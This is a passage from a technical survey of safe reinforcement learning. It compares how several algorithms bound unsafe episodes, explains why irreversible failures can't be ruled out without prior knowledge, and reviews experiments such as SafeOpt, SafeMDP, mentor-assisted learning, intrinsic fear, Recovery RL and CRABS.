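where $m$ is again the largest margin that any policy achieves. This doesn't grow with $T$, so it is a constant bound on the number of unsafe episodes. In the workshop it comes to about 30,000 shifts, whereas the relaxed inspector discards press C after fewer than 18 hours of use on average. The inspector's task is much easier, because it tests a few presses separately and doesn't have to find a policy for a whole shift.

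The bound is constant with high probability but not in expectation, because the learner may mistakenly accept an unsafe policy and rely on it forever. Setting $\delta=1/T$ would keep the failed runs' contribution to the expected number of unsafe episodes below 1, but the estimation phase would then grow with $\log T$, so the bound on that expected number is logarithmic.

Strict safety can also make learning very slow. With a single goal and a known safe policy, CSTRL is guaranteed to come within 0.5 of the best reward only after about 77 billion shifts in the workshop. OptPess-LP's average shortfall falls to 0.5 after about 8 million shifts. CSTRL's bound depends on $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$, and its generality probably explains some of the difference.

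In the table below, $m$ is the margin and all guarantees hold with high probability. "Excess" means expected cost above the limit.

| Algorithm | What the bound counts | Growth over $T$ episodes | Prior knowledge | Loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues | Excess, no cancellation | $\sqrt T$ | None | $\sqrt T$ |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP, Efroni and colleagues | Excess, with cancellation | $\sqrt T$ | A strictly safe policy exists | $\sqrt T$ |
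| OptPess-LP, Liu and colleagues | Unsafe episodes | Zero | A strictly safe policy and its cost | $\sqrt T/m$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual, Liu and colleagues | Excess, with cancellation | Constant | Only the cost of a strictly safe policy | $\sqrt T/m$ |
| Regularised primal-dual, Müller and colleagues | Excess, no cancellation | $T^{0.93}$ | A margin that some policy achieves | $T^{0.93}$ |
| SUCBVI, Xiong and colleagues | Excess in each state visited, no cancellation | $\sqrt T$, or powers of $\log T$ with a gap | A policy that avoids all unsafe states exists | $\sqrt T$ |
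| CV-OPS, Stradi and colleagues | Excess, no cancellation | Constant | A strictly safe policy exists | Slower than $T$ |
| Strict version, Liu, Li and Yang | Excess of the returned mixture | Zero after about $SAh^5/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$ episodes | Rewards, costs and the largest margin | At most $\varepsilon$ per episode for the returned mixture |
| CSTRL, Li and colleagues | Unsafe episodes, averaged over the learner's own draws | Zero | A strictly safe policy and its costs | About $1/\sqrt T$ per episode for the returned policy |
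| CSTRL with an estimation phase, Li and colleagues | Unsafe episodes, averaged over the learner's own draws | Constant | A strictly safe policy exists | About $1/\sqrt{T-t_s}$ per episode for the returned policy |

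## Can a learner avoid failures altogether when one may be irreversible?

A bound of 20 unsafe actions doesn't help if the first one can burn down the workshop. Both inspectors discard a press only after it has caused damage, so they must be able to continue after that damage. OptPess-LP avoids unsafe episodes from the start, but only because someone gives it a safe policy and that policy's cost.

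Without prior knowledge of which actions are safe, no learner can guarantee zero failures. Suppose a machine has two unlabelled levers, one that starts it and one that destroys it. The learner has to choose before it has seen anything, so it pulls the left lever with some probability $p$ that can't depend on which lever is which. It destroys the machine with probability $p$ if the left lever is the destructive one, and with probability $1-p$ if the right one is. In at least one of these cases, the chance of destruction is at least one half. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The learner never makes more than one unsafe pull, but one is enough to destroy the machine.

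A learner that never acts is safe but learns nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that sees a description of each situation and then either acts or abstains. Abstaining earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The reward for acting can fall by at most $L$ for each unit of distance from a familiar situation where acting is known to be rewarding. Suppose a run lasts $T=1{,}000$ rounds, $L=1$, and every situation is 1,000 units from the familiar one. Acting either earns 1 every time or loses 999 every time, with equal probability. A learner that ever acts then has an expected regret of at least 499.5, and one that never acts has an expected regret of 500. More rounds don't help, because the distance in the proof can grow with $T$.

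### Growing a safe region from a known starting point

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) assume in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* that the learner starts with a "seed" set of safe choices and that similar choices have similar results. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried choice from the results of similar ones, with a margin of error. They applied it to film recommendations and to electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting could be painful.

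Suppose a press has a speed dial marked in whole strokes per minute, and its frame cracks for good if it gets hotter than 90 degrees. The owner knows that 40 strokes is safe and that one stroke more or less changes the temperature by at most $L=1$ degree. Let $u(x)$ be the highest plausible temperature at speed $x$, given the measurements so far. The learner may add a speed $x'$ to its safe set if some speed $x$ already in the set satisfies

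$$u(x)+L\,|x-x'|\le 90.$$

(Sui and colleagues write the rule for a reward that must stay above a threshold, but it works the same way for a temperature that must stay below one.) With a measurement error of up to 2 degrees, the safe set might grow like this:

| Speed tested | Measured temperature | Highest plausible temperature | Fastest speed now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 72 | 58 |
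| 58 | 80 | 82 | 66 |
| 66 | 85 | 87 | 69 |
| 69 | 87 | 89 | 70 |
| 70 | 87.7 | 89.7 | 70 |

The steps shrink as the press gets hotter. Repeated measurements would reduce the error and allow the learner to go slightly further, but never to the exact limit. SafeOpt also has to find the best speed, so it considers both speeds that might enlarge the safe set and speeds that might be the best. It tests the one it is least certain about, which isn't always the fastest permitted speed.

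With probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe choice, however long it runs, so its handicap is zero. After a finite number of tests, it also finds a choice whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best it could safely reach.

This guarantee depends on the thermometer as well as the smoothness. A record of whether the frame has cracked would be "no" at 40, 58 and 70 strokes, so it would give no warning before the frame failed. Castellano and colleagues' inspectors see only this kind of damage signal. SafeOpt therefore solves a different problem from theirs, in which the learner can measure how close it is to danger while it is still safe.

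The margins in the proof are also extremely wide. They extend $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations from the prediction, where

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta).$$

Here $B$ limits how irregular the unknown function can be, and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ tests can reveal about it. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma_t=1$, the margin at the hundredth test is over 360 standard deviations. A learner that used this margin would stay close to its starting point for a long time.

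The learner may also have to give up good choices that it can't reach safely. Suppose the press overheats between 74 and 80 strokes because of a vibration, but runs cool again at 90 strokes, where it earns most. To add 90 strokes to the safe set, the learner needs a speed $x$ below 74 with $u(x)+L(90-x)\le90$. Every speed $z$ between $x$ and 90 would then be safe too, because its temperature is at most $u(x)+L(z-x)$, which is smaller. But the speeds between 74 and 80 aren't safe, so no such $x$ exists and the learner can never cross the gap, however narrow it is. With several dials, it might be able to go around the unsafe settings.

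For this reason, Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best choice it can reach rather than the best overall. If the press earns 7 an hour at 70 strokes and 9 at 90, a learner stuck at 70 forgoes 2 million over a million hours, and SafeOpt still counts as having succeeded. The relaxed inspector gives up safe arms because of bad luck or because they are close to the limit, whereas SafeOpt can give up arms well within the limit because it cannot reach them safely.

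### Keeping a way back

In an MDP, a state can be harmless in itself and still have no safe way out, like the ramp that the robot trolley rolled onto. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended safe-set expansion to this case. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a new state only if it meets three conditions:

- Measurements at nearby states show that it is safe.
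- The learner can reach it from the current safe set.
- A path leads back to that set through states that are also known to be safe.

The barrier learner needed two falls to find out that the ramp was doomed. SafeMDP would never roll onto it, because it is given in advance where every action leads and can compute that there is no way back. This is a strong assumption, since it rules out random transitions and leaves only the safety of the states unknown.

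Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, with a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. A crater in one corner had sides too steep to climb out of. The rover made up to 525 measurements and explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move. One version without the return condition soon got stuck in a place with no safe way onward, and another without the safety condition crossed the edge of the crater.

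The settings in this test didn't come from the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is right, a move that barely passes this test has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. They partly made up for this by setting the limit at 25 degrees instead of 30. They also had to tune the model to get both safety and reasonable coverage at the map's resolution, and a rover on unknown ground couldn't do that tuning by trial and error.

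They explain the choice of margin by saying that each step beyond the known safe area uses up part of a "probability budget" for failure. If each of 1,000 steps carries an independent risk of 0.1%, the rover has a 37% chance of surviving them all. The total risk of an endless journey can stay within 5% only if the permitted risk per step keeps shrinking. One way is to allow a risk proportional to $1/k^2$ on step $k$, which gives about 3% for the first step and 0.0003% for the hundredth.

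### When the learner doesn't know what its actions do

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that the learner knows where its actions lead. Their method, SBSRL, starts from a rough model of the system, such as a simulator, and a known limit on how wrong that model can be. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw many possible versions of the system at random from the model.
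2. Before each episode, adjust these versions so that they agree with the data so far.
3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that stay within a slightly tightened cost limit in every version.
4. Require the policy to visit states uncertain enough to be informative. If no safe policy does, stop exploring and keep the best safe policy.

With enough versions, at least one is probably close to the real system, in which case a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe in reality. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every episode satisfies the cost limit. SBSRL also stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in a certain region. That region contains only policies that the learner can reach from its starting policies by gradual changes without ever breaking a tightened limit. As with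 the speed dial, better policies may exist outside this region.

For $\delta=0.05$ and a system with four state variables, the theorem requires at least 8,900 versions of the system when the error limit $B$ is 2 in the paper's units, and at least 197 million when $B$ is 3. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice. They also assume that at least one policy is safe by a clear margin under every version the initial model allows, so the learner again starts with a safe policy.

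In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best reward. A version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit in both tasks. Even with unlimited data, an average can leave out the information needed to detect danger. Suppose a trolley is two metres from the edge of a dock. One action always moves it one metre, and another moves it zero or two metres with equal probability. Both move it one metre on average, but only the second can take it to the edge in one move. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner given only the average next state can't avoid irreversible outcomes.

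The main comparison was with ActSafe, which Yarden As and colleagues published in 2025. ActSafe first explores to learn about the system, under cautious safety limits, and only then pursues reward. It has similar guarantees in theory, but according to Vignola and colleagues, its worst-case calculation is generally intractable, so the practical version uses approximations that lose those guarantees. On one of the balancing tasks, SBSRL learned a good policy in fewer episodes because it collected reward while exploring.

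Vignola and colleagues also ran SBSRL on a fast remote-controlled car that had to drive round a pile of tyres. They used neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, so the theorem no longer applied, and they took the initial knowledge from recordings of earlier drives. Over three runs the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its limit on cost, defined as the energy lost in collisions. The car could therefore hit the tyres gently and carry on.

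SBSRL and ActSafe limit expected cost, which only weakly protects against irreversible harm. If a wrecked car has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, an episode with a 1% chance of a wreck counts as safe, and these risks add up over episodes as they do over the rover's steps. An operator could set a lower limit when planning more episodes, but the learner would then need an almost perfectly safe starting policy. This approach also assumes that someone returns the car to the start after each episode.

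### Asking someone who knows

A learner that can't measure danger from a distance may be able to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the learner a mentor, who shows what they would do in the present situation whenever the learner asks. The learner never sees how risky an action was. Let $s_t$ be its probability of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that it has avoided it so far, and $s_t^m$ the mentor's probability in the same situation. The regret is

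$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}s_t^m-\prod_{t=1}^{T}s_t,$$

the difference between their chances of getting through all $T$ rounds. The aim is for this difference to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the learner asks in a shrinking share of rounds.

The learner also has to judge when one situation is like another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that copying what the mentor did in a situation at distance $r$ from the current one adds at most $Lr$ to the risk.

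Even this isn't enough in general. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a small risk of catastrophe that rises to 0.00005 in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. The mentor knows the safe action everywhere, but the learner can't infer the safe action in one section from what the mentor does in another. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 questions sees the mentor act in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Its average risk is about 0.00001 per round, which leaves it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving all million rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the number of sections grow with $T$ and prove that any learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have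 avoided.

Their positive result therefore adds an assumption: the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. (They measure simplicity by the VC or Littlestone dimension, which limit how many arbitrary patterns the class can produce.) The follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues has a similar algorithm with slightly different rates, and the method is easier to follow with its numbers. Take a million rounds, situations described by one number and $L=1$, and leave out constants and logarithms:

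- The learner asks in about 31,600 randomly chosen rounds. It learns to predict the mentor so well that it would choose differently in only about 32 rounds.
- It also asks whenever its proposed action has no precedent within a distance of 0.001. A mistake therefore adds at most 0.001 to the risk.
- The total extra risk is at most about $32\times0.001$, or 3.2%.

The price rises quickly with the number of features needed to describe a situation, again for a million rounds and without constants and logarithms:

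| Features | Extra risk (2024) | Questions (2024) | Extra risk (2025) | Questions (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 3.2% | 31,600 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 251,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 | 53% | 534,000 |

With ten features, the learner asks questions more than half the time, and the bound on its risk is still useless. Asking more questions reduces the risk, and the two papers make this trade-off differently.

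These bounds assume the learner knows how long it will run. If it doesn't, it can restart repeatedly, making each stretch twice as long as the last, as OptPess-LP could. With one feature and a first stretch of a million rounds, the 2025 rates give extra risks of 3.2%, 2.7%, 2.2% and so on for successive stretches, which add up to about 20% over an endless run. The extra chance of ever causing a catastrophe therefore has a constant bound, but the learner must keep asking questions forever, though less and less often.

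This extra risk comes on top of the mentor's own, so a learner with a careless mentor is only guaranteed to be about as careless. The learner also needs a reliable way to recognize unfamiliar situations. The follow-up calls this a major open problem and says the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

A learner can easily avoid catastrophe if it doesn't have to earn any reward. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether a learner that cannot start over, in an MDP with irreversible actions, could also earn nearly as much as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. The follow-up shows that it can, under the same kinds of assumptions. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so a learner that falls into a trap loses reward in every remaining round. One catastrophe can lose at most about $T$, the largest possible reward, so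 a total extra risk of 3.2% means an expected loss of at most about 3.2% of that reward. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, which a learner could eventually ask about one by one.

### Must an optimal learner try everything?

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that demanding optimality is dangerous. They call a learner strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current situation. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a theoretical learner of this kind, called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more.

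The argument compares two worlds, as proofs of lower bounds for bandits do. Suppose such a learner controls the trolley, which repeatedly passes the edge of the loading dock.

1. Assume that after some point the learner never again drives off the edge.
2. Imagine a second world that has been identical so far, but in which driving off the edge once more would bring the highest possible reward for ever.
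3. The learner sees the same things in both worlds, so it stays on the dock in both.
4. In the second world it keeps passing up the highest possible reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the assumption that it is optimal in every environment.

The learner must therefore try every course of action that a computer could carry out, infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If the trolley has a 1% chance of being destroyed each time it drives off the edge, it has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and in the long run its destruction is certain. The learner can avoid destruction only if the danger becomes inaccessible, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it "incapacitated". They prove that, with probability one, the learner ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

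The proof assumes that the real world has no "heaven", where a learner could get close to the highest possible reward forever. A learner already there would have nothing to gain from the dock, so the fourth step would fail. The assumption is mild, and Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal learners known so far behave this way even without it.

The theorem depends much more on the demand for optimality in *every* computable environment. This requires the learner to take seriously a world in which the 501st fall brings eternal reward, although the first 500 only did damage. If the learner may assume that similar actions have similar results, or knows where its actions lead, it can rule out many of these worlds, and the argument no longer shows that it must go over the edge. The theorem is therefore an argument against one very ambitious standard, not proof that every competent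 learner destroys itself.

"Incapacitated" also covers some harmless outcomes. If the owner puts a railing along the dock, the trolley counts as incapacitated under the theorem because it can no longer fall to its destruction. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it could no longer destroy itself. This is plausible for an agent with many options, but not for a trolley. The theorem also sets no deadline, so the predicted destruction could come long after the trolley has worn out.

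The standard is also odd because it measures the learner's performance only from its current state. After the fall every action is equally worthless, so anything a wrecked trolley does counts as optimal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues criticise the standard for this reason.

A learner that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs needn't try everything. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, but the learner initially believes there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action in the first round is worthwhile. But if the learner tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come, and expects to lose more than it would gain by trying again. From then on it always takes the 0.5. There is a 1% chance that it is wrong and will miss the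 higher reward for ever, much as the relaxed inspector accepts a small chance of losing a good press.

Cohen and colleagues propose another approach, a learner called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. It may do better than the mentor, because it plans for itself using what it has learned. But it is only as safe as the mentor's exploration, and the idealised version has to consider every computable environment, which no real computer can do.

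### A limited number of failures

Many failures are harmful but not fatal. Suppose a broken press can't be repaired, and the owner can lose a few before going out of business. Of ten presses, five will never break and five eventually will, but nobody knows which. The flawless inspector keeps using every press on its list, so it breaks all five bad ones and bankrupts any owner who can't afford five losses.

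A satisficing learner does better. It picks a press at random, keeps it until it breaks, and only then picks another. It bankrupts the owner only if it picks one bad press too many before its first good one:

| Losses the owner can afford | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0% |

The handicap counts a failure that ruins the business the same as one the owner can absorb. When the budget of failures is limited, settling for the first press that works is much safer than sorting good presses from bad, but the learner may then use the least profitable good press forever. If it has failures left in the budget, it could use them to look for a better one. Alonso Marco and colleagues (2020) developed a method along these lines for Bayesian optimisation, the family that includes SafeOpt. The method sets how much risk it takes according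 to a fixed budget of failures.

In "survival bandits" the budget is money, which the learner gains or loses in each round. The run ends if its total falls below a set level. Even the best arm can lead to ruin. If an arm wins 1 credit with probability 60% and loses 1 otherwise, a learner that starts with 3 credits and always plays this arm eventually goes broke with probability $(0.4/0.6)^3$, or about 30%. With 10 credits the probability is 1.7%. A learner that doesn't know which arm is best faces a higher risk, and if it is ruined it loses all the reward it would have earned later. Charles Riou, Junya Honda and Masashi Sugiyama proved that no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$ in this problem.

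Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm tolerates larger losses in longer runs, because a learner with a million rounds can make up for a loss of 1,000 that would be a disaster with only 500 rounds left. The learner acts only in situations within a distance of $\ln T$ from the familiar one and abstains everywhere else, so a mistake loses at most about $L\ln T$. It divides the region where it may act into small cells and stops acting in a cell once the evidence shows that acting there does harm. If situations come from a fixed distribution, the learner's average regret per round falls to zero.

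With one feature and constants left out, the regret bound improves on never acting only after about 25 million rounds, and later still with more features. The bound's main term after $T$ rounds is $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^2$, which is 1.9 million after a million rounds, while a learner that never acts has a regret of at most a million. Liaw and Plaut also point out that a long enough run can make up for any error in their model, because the loss is finite. Their result therefore doesn't cover a trap that the learner can never leave.

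## What do experiments with neural networks show when failures are counted?

The barrier's guarantee depends on a table that permanently marks state-action pairs as unsafe. The table has a finite number of pairs, and every damage event rules out one of them. A robot that steers by camera, or measures its speed on a continuous scale, has too many states for a table, so it uses a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that estimates values from what the robot observes.

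Both parts of the argument then fail. All the network's outputs depend on the same weights, so training on one situation can change its output for another that it had correctly marked as unsafe. And a learner with a continuous range of states almost never meets the same state-action pair twice, so one failure may not prevent the next. Without a proof, the best evidence comes from experiments that count failures during training, not just in tests of the finished policy.

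### Forgetting a known danger

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which replace the table in Q-learning with a neural network. A DQN trains on random samples of its stored past steps. As its policy improves, it visits dangerous states less often, so they make up a shrinking share of the data. If it stores only recent steps, the last accident eventually drops out of the data.

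Storing every step only slows this down. Suppose a learner falls 100 times in its first million steps and then not at all. After those million steps, about one in 310 random batches of 32 stored steps includes a fall, but after 100 million steps only about one in 31,000 does. With so few falls in its training data, the policy can drift back towards the danger.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show this. A player on a hill moves left or right by 0.01 per turn, plus random noise of about the same size, and falls off if its position goes below 0 or above 1. The reward increases to the right, which is uphill. The game should be easy, since a player that always heads back towards the middle would fall less than once in $10^{40}$ moves. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it switched to always moving right and kept falling off. On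 Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, the DQN's catastrophes settled at a constant rate per turn.

Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. The learner stores the states that preceded each catastrophe separately and always draws half of this network's training examples from them, so old catastrophes remain in the training data. It subtracts the predicted danger, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from its estimate of future reward.

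In Adventure Seeker, every learner with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, with a warning window of five steps, some learners survived for millions of steps, but others had many catastrophes because the network detected the danger too late to correct it. A 20-step window worked better. Simply replaying catastrophes more often did not improve on the ordinary DQN.

The results on Atari games were mixed. When each lost life was counted as a catastrophe, intrinsic fear gave higher reward and fewer catastrophes than the DQN on Asteroids. On Seaquest it also gave higher reward, but the catastrophe rate was similar. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the learner may have gained more reward by trading lives for points.

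The paper's main theorem bounds lost reward, not the number of catastrophes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, the average loss is at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda=40$, the value used in Adventure Seeker, this bound is below 1, the largest possible loss, only if $\epsilon$ is below 2.5%.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) covers methods that learn a "certificate", a function meant to show that a system will stay stable or safe. For one main class of these methods, the review lists as an open problem whether a certificate stays valid when a neural network only approximates it and the learner moves into situations unlike its training data.

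### An equation with several solutions

Castellano and colleagues adapted the barrier to neural networks in their 2024 paper on safety critics, which are functions that estimate how dangerous an action is. They assume that each action has a certain outcome and write $b(s,a)=1$ for an unsafe pair and $b(s,a)=0$ for a safe one. If $i(s)=1$ marks a failure state and action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, then

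$$b(s,a)=i(s)+(1-i(s))\min_{a'}b(s',a').$$

Under the "binary Bellman equation", a state-action pair is unsafe if the learner has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe.

The equation has several solutions because it can be circular. Suppose the robot trolley starts in a yard, where it can stay or drive through a one-way door into the hall. In the hall it can brake and stay there, or roll onto the ramp and eventually fall. Braking in the hall leads back to the hall, so the equation says only that braking is safe if the hall is safe, and the hall is safe if braking is. Calling both unsafe is just as consistent. If we call a room safe when at least one action in it is, there are four combinations:

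| Yard | Hall | Does it solve the equation? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Yes, and it is the true answer |
| Safe | Unsafe | Yes, but it rules out a safe room |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Yes, but it leaves no permitted action |
| Unsafe | Safe | No, because the trolley can drive from the yard to a safe room |

Castellano and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Every solution except the one that labels everything unsafe describes a region where the learner can stay forever without failing, and which it can't enter from outside. A pair with $b=0$ must lead to a state that hasn't failed and has another action with $b=0$, and so on without end. An exact solution can therefore be too cautious but never too permissive, so choosing the wrong one lowers reward without making the learner less safe.

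Ordinary value functions and many safety critics avoid this ambiguity by discounting the future, which makes the solution unique. One example is the risk measure in Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. For a deterministic policy and a yes-or-no failure signal, it equals $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first failure. With $\gamma=0.99$, this gives 0.90 for a failure 10 steps away, 0.37 at 100 steps and 0.007 at 500 steps. The exact value is zero only if the policy never fails, but an error of 0.01 in a network's estimates makes 0.007 indistinguishable from zero. A stricter cut-off catches failures further away but also excludes more safe actions.

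Starting with every pair marked safe, which works for a table, isn't enough for a network, because each correction also affects other pairs, and the errors may spread until it calls everything unsafe. Castellano and colleagues therefore give it some pairs that they already know are safe. Training then works as follows:

1. Fit the network to the known safe pairs.
2. Run ten episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network currently labels safe, and store every step.
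3. Use the right-hand side of the equation to label the stored steps, and add those that come out unsafe to the training data.
4. Train until the network classifies all this data correctly, then recompute the labels. Repeat until the two agree, and go back to step 2.

This procedure makes the network consistent with the data, but the theorem requires the equation to hold for every possible pair, so the guarantee doesn't carry over. The network could still label an unvisited doomed state as safe. It could also label a safe action as unsafe, and the error could go uncorrected because the learner avoids that action and the only "safe" labels in the data are the ones it was given. The network could also forget early failures. The store holds 50,000 steps, or 250 full-length episodes, so if new steps replace the oldest ones, a long enough run will remove those failures from the data.

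In the experiment, the learner chose among five torques to keep a simulated pendulum from falling past the horizontal. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps. Each began in a state that a separate calculation had shown to be safe, but few real robots would have such a calculation available. The comparison method, the Safety Bellman Equation (SBE), received the pendulum's distance from failure after each step, not just whether it had fallen.

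Averaged over five training runs, the new method had significantly fewer failures during training than SBE, though the paper gives the counts only as a graph. After training, it was safe in almost every test episode. SBE matched that only with its most conservative cut-offs, which left it fewer actions to choose from. The only task was to keep the pendulum up, so the test doesn't show how much reward an agent would lose by being cautious.

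### Slower is not the same as stopping

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) prove a bound on the total number of failures during training. Their critic is designed to overestimate the probability of failure. Before each step, the learner draws up to 100 possible actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

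The bound grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, and it requires the permitted failure probability to shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt t$. Failures become rarer, but their total can grow without limit. To keep the total below a constant, the permitted probability would have to shrink faster, as the Mars rover's permitted risk per step does.

The experiments kept the limit fixed at a 3% chance of failure per episode, which allows failures to continue at a steady rate. The tasks included steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, and walking on four legs without falling. In four training runs per task, with 500-step episodes, the method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better reward.

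Even with the limit set to zero, "quite a few failures" occurred early on, while the critic was still inaccurate. The average dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

Many recent papers don't count failures. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) add a small bonus for staying within a cost limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty as the learner crosses the limit. They judge the method by whether average cost stays within the limit, but a policy can meet that test and still fail repeatedly.

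Hao and colleagues come closer to a finite guarantee by proving that after a bounded number of updates, the policy's predicted risk falls below a set level and stays there. The proof assumes that the learner can compute the direction of each update exactly, and it doesn't limit the number of failures before or after that point. In their emergency-braking test, the finished policy was safe from every starting state they checked, and its average performance was within about 1% of the best possible. These results don't show how many crashes happened during training.

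### Failures before the count begins

A learner can fail very few times during training if it learned from many failures beforehand. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses one policy to pursue the task and another to return to safety. A safety critic estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes, and if the risk is too high, the recovery policy acts instead.

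Before this training starts, the critic and the recovery policy learn from stored examples of violations. The researchers made these on purpose, for instance by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle:

| Task | Stored steps | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 |
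| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 |
| The same with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 |
| Real surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 |

The published failure curves start after this stage, so they leave out these violations. The comparison between methods is still mostly fair, because every competing method with a safety critic received the same data. But the curves don't show how many failures the robot needs in total. A controlled bump at low speed may be much less harmful than an accident during learning, which is why the data is collected this way.

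Recovery RL did much worse without this preparation. Switching off later updates to the critic and recovery policy did much less harm. On the block-lifting task, 1,000 stored steps worked nearly as well as 20,000. If the share of violations was the same in both sets, the smaller one contained about 18 violations instead of 363.

Thananjeyan and colleagues score each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding one to both. By this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the real robot. But the ratio can level off or rise while failures continue at a steady rate. For example, if a learner keeps failing in 5 of every 100 episodes and succeeds in the other 95, its ratio approaches 19.

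The paper also records whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. In the position-based maze and the basic block-lifting task, the recovery policy was in control for at least 83% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery came too late or didn't work. On the real robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation happened, so the critic detected none of the dangers that led to collisions.

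### Training runs with no failures

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aimed for no failures during training. Their method, CRABS, is given a safe policy that earns little reward and is told which states count as failures. It has to learn how its actions affect the system, and therefore which states make failure unavoidable.

CRABS learns a function $h(s)$ that defines the region where $h(s)\ge0$. The region must include the starting state, exclude every failure state and be impossible to leave under the current policy. The learner checks the last condition against several neural-network models of the system, much as sampling-based safe reinforcement learning checks a policy against many possible versions of the system. It repeatedly searches for a state in the region from which one of the models predicts that the policy will leave, then adjusts $h$ to prevent this.

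The learner then explores with a slightly random version of its policy. If it samples no action that the models predict will stay inside the region, it falls back on the policy it has already checked. The new data make the models more accurate, so the region can grow and the policy can improve.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four balancing tasks, three of which reward the learner for going close to failure. In one, the learner had to hold a pendulum at the largest angle it could sustain. In another, it earned more reward for swinging a pole on a cart wider but had to keep the pole from reaching the horizontal. CRABS had no violations in four runs on each task.

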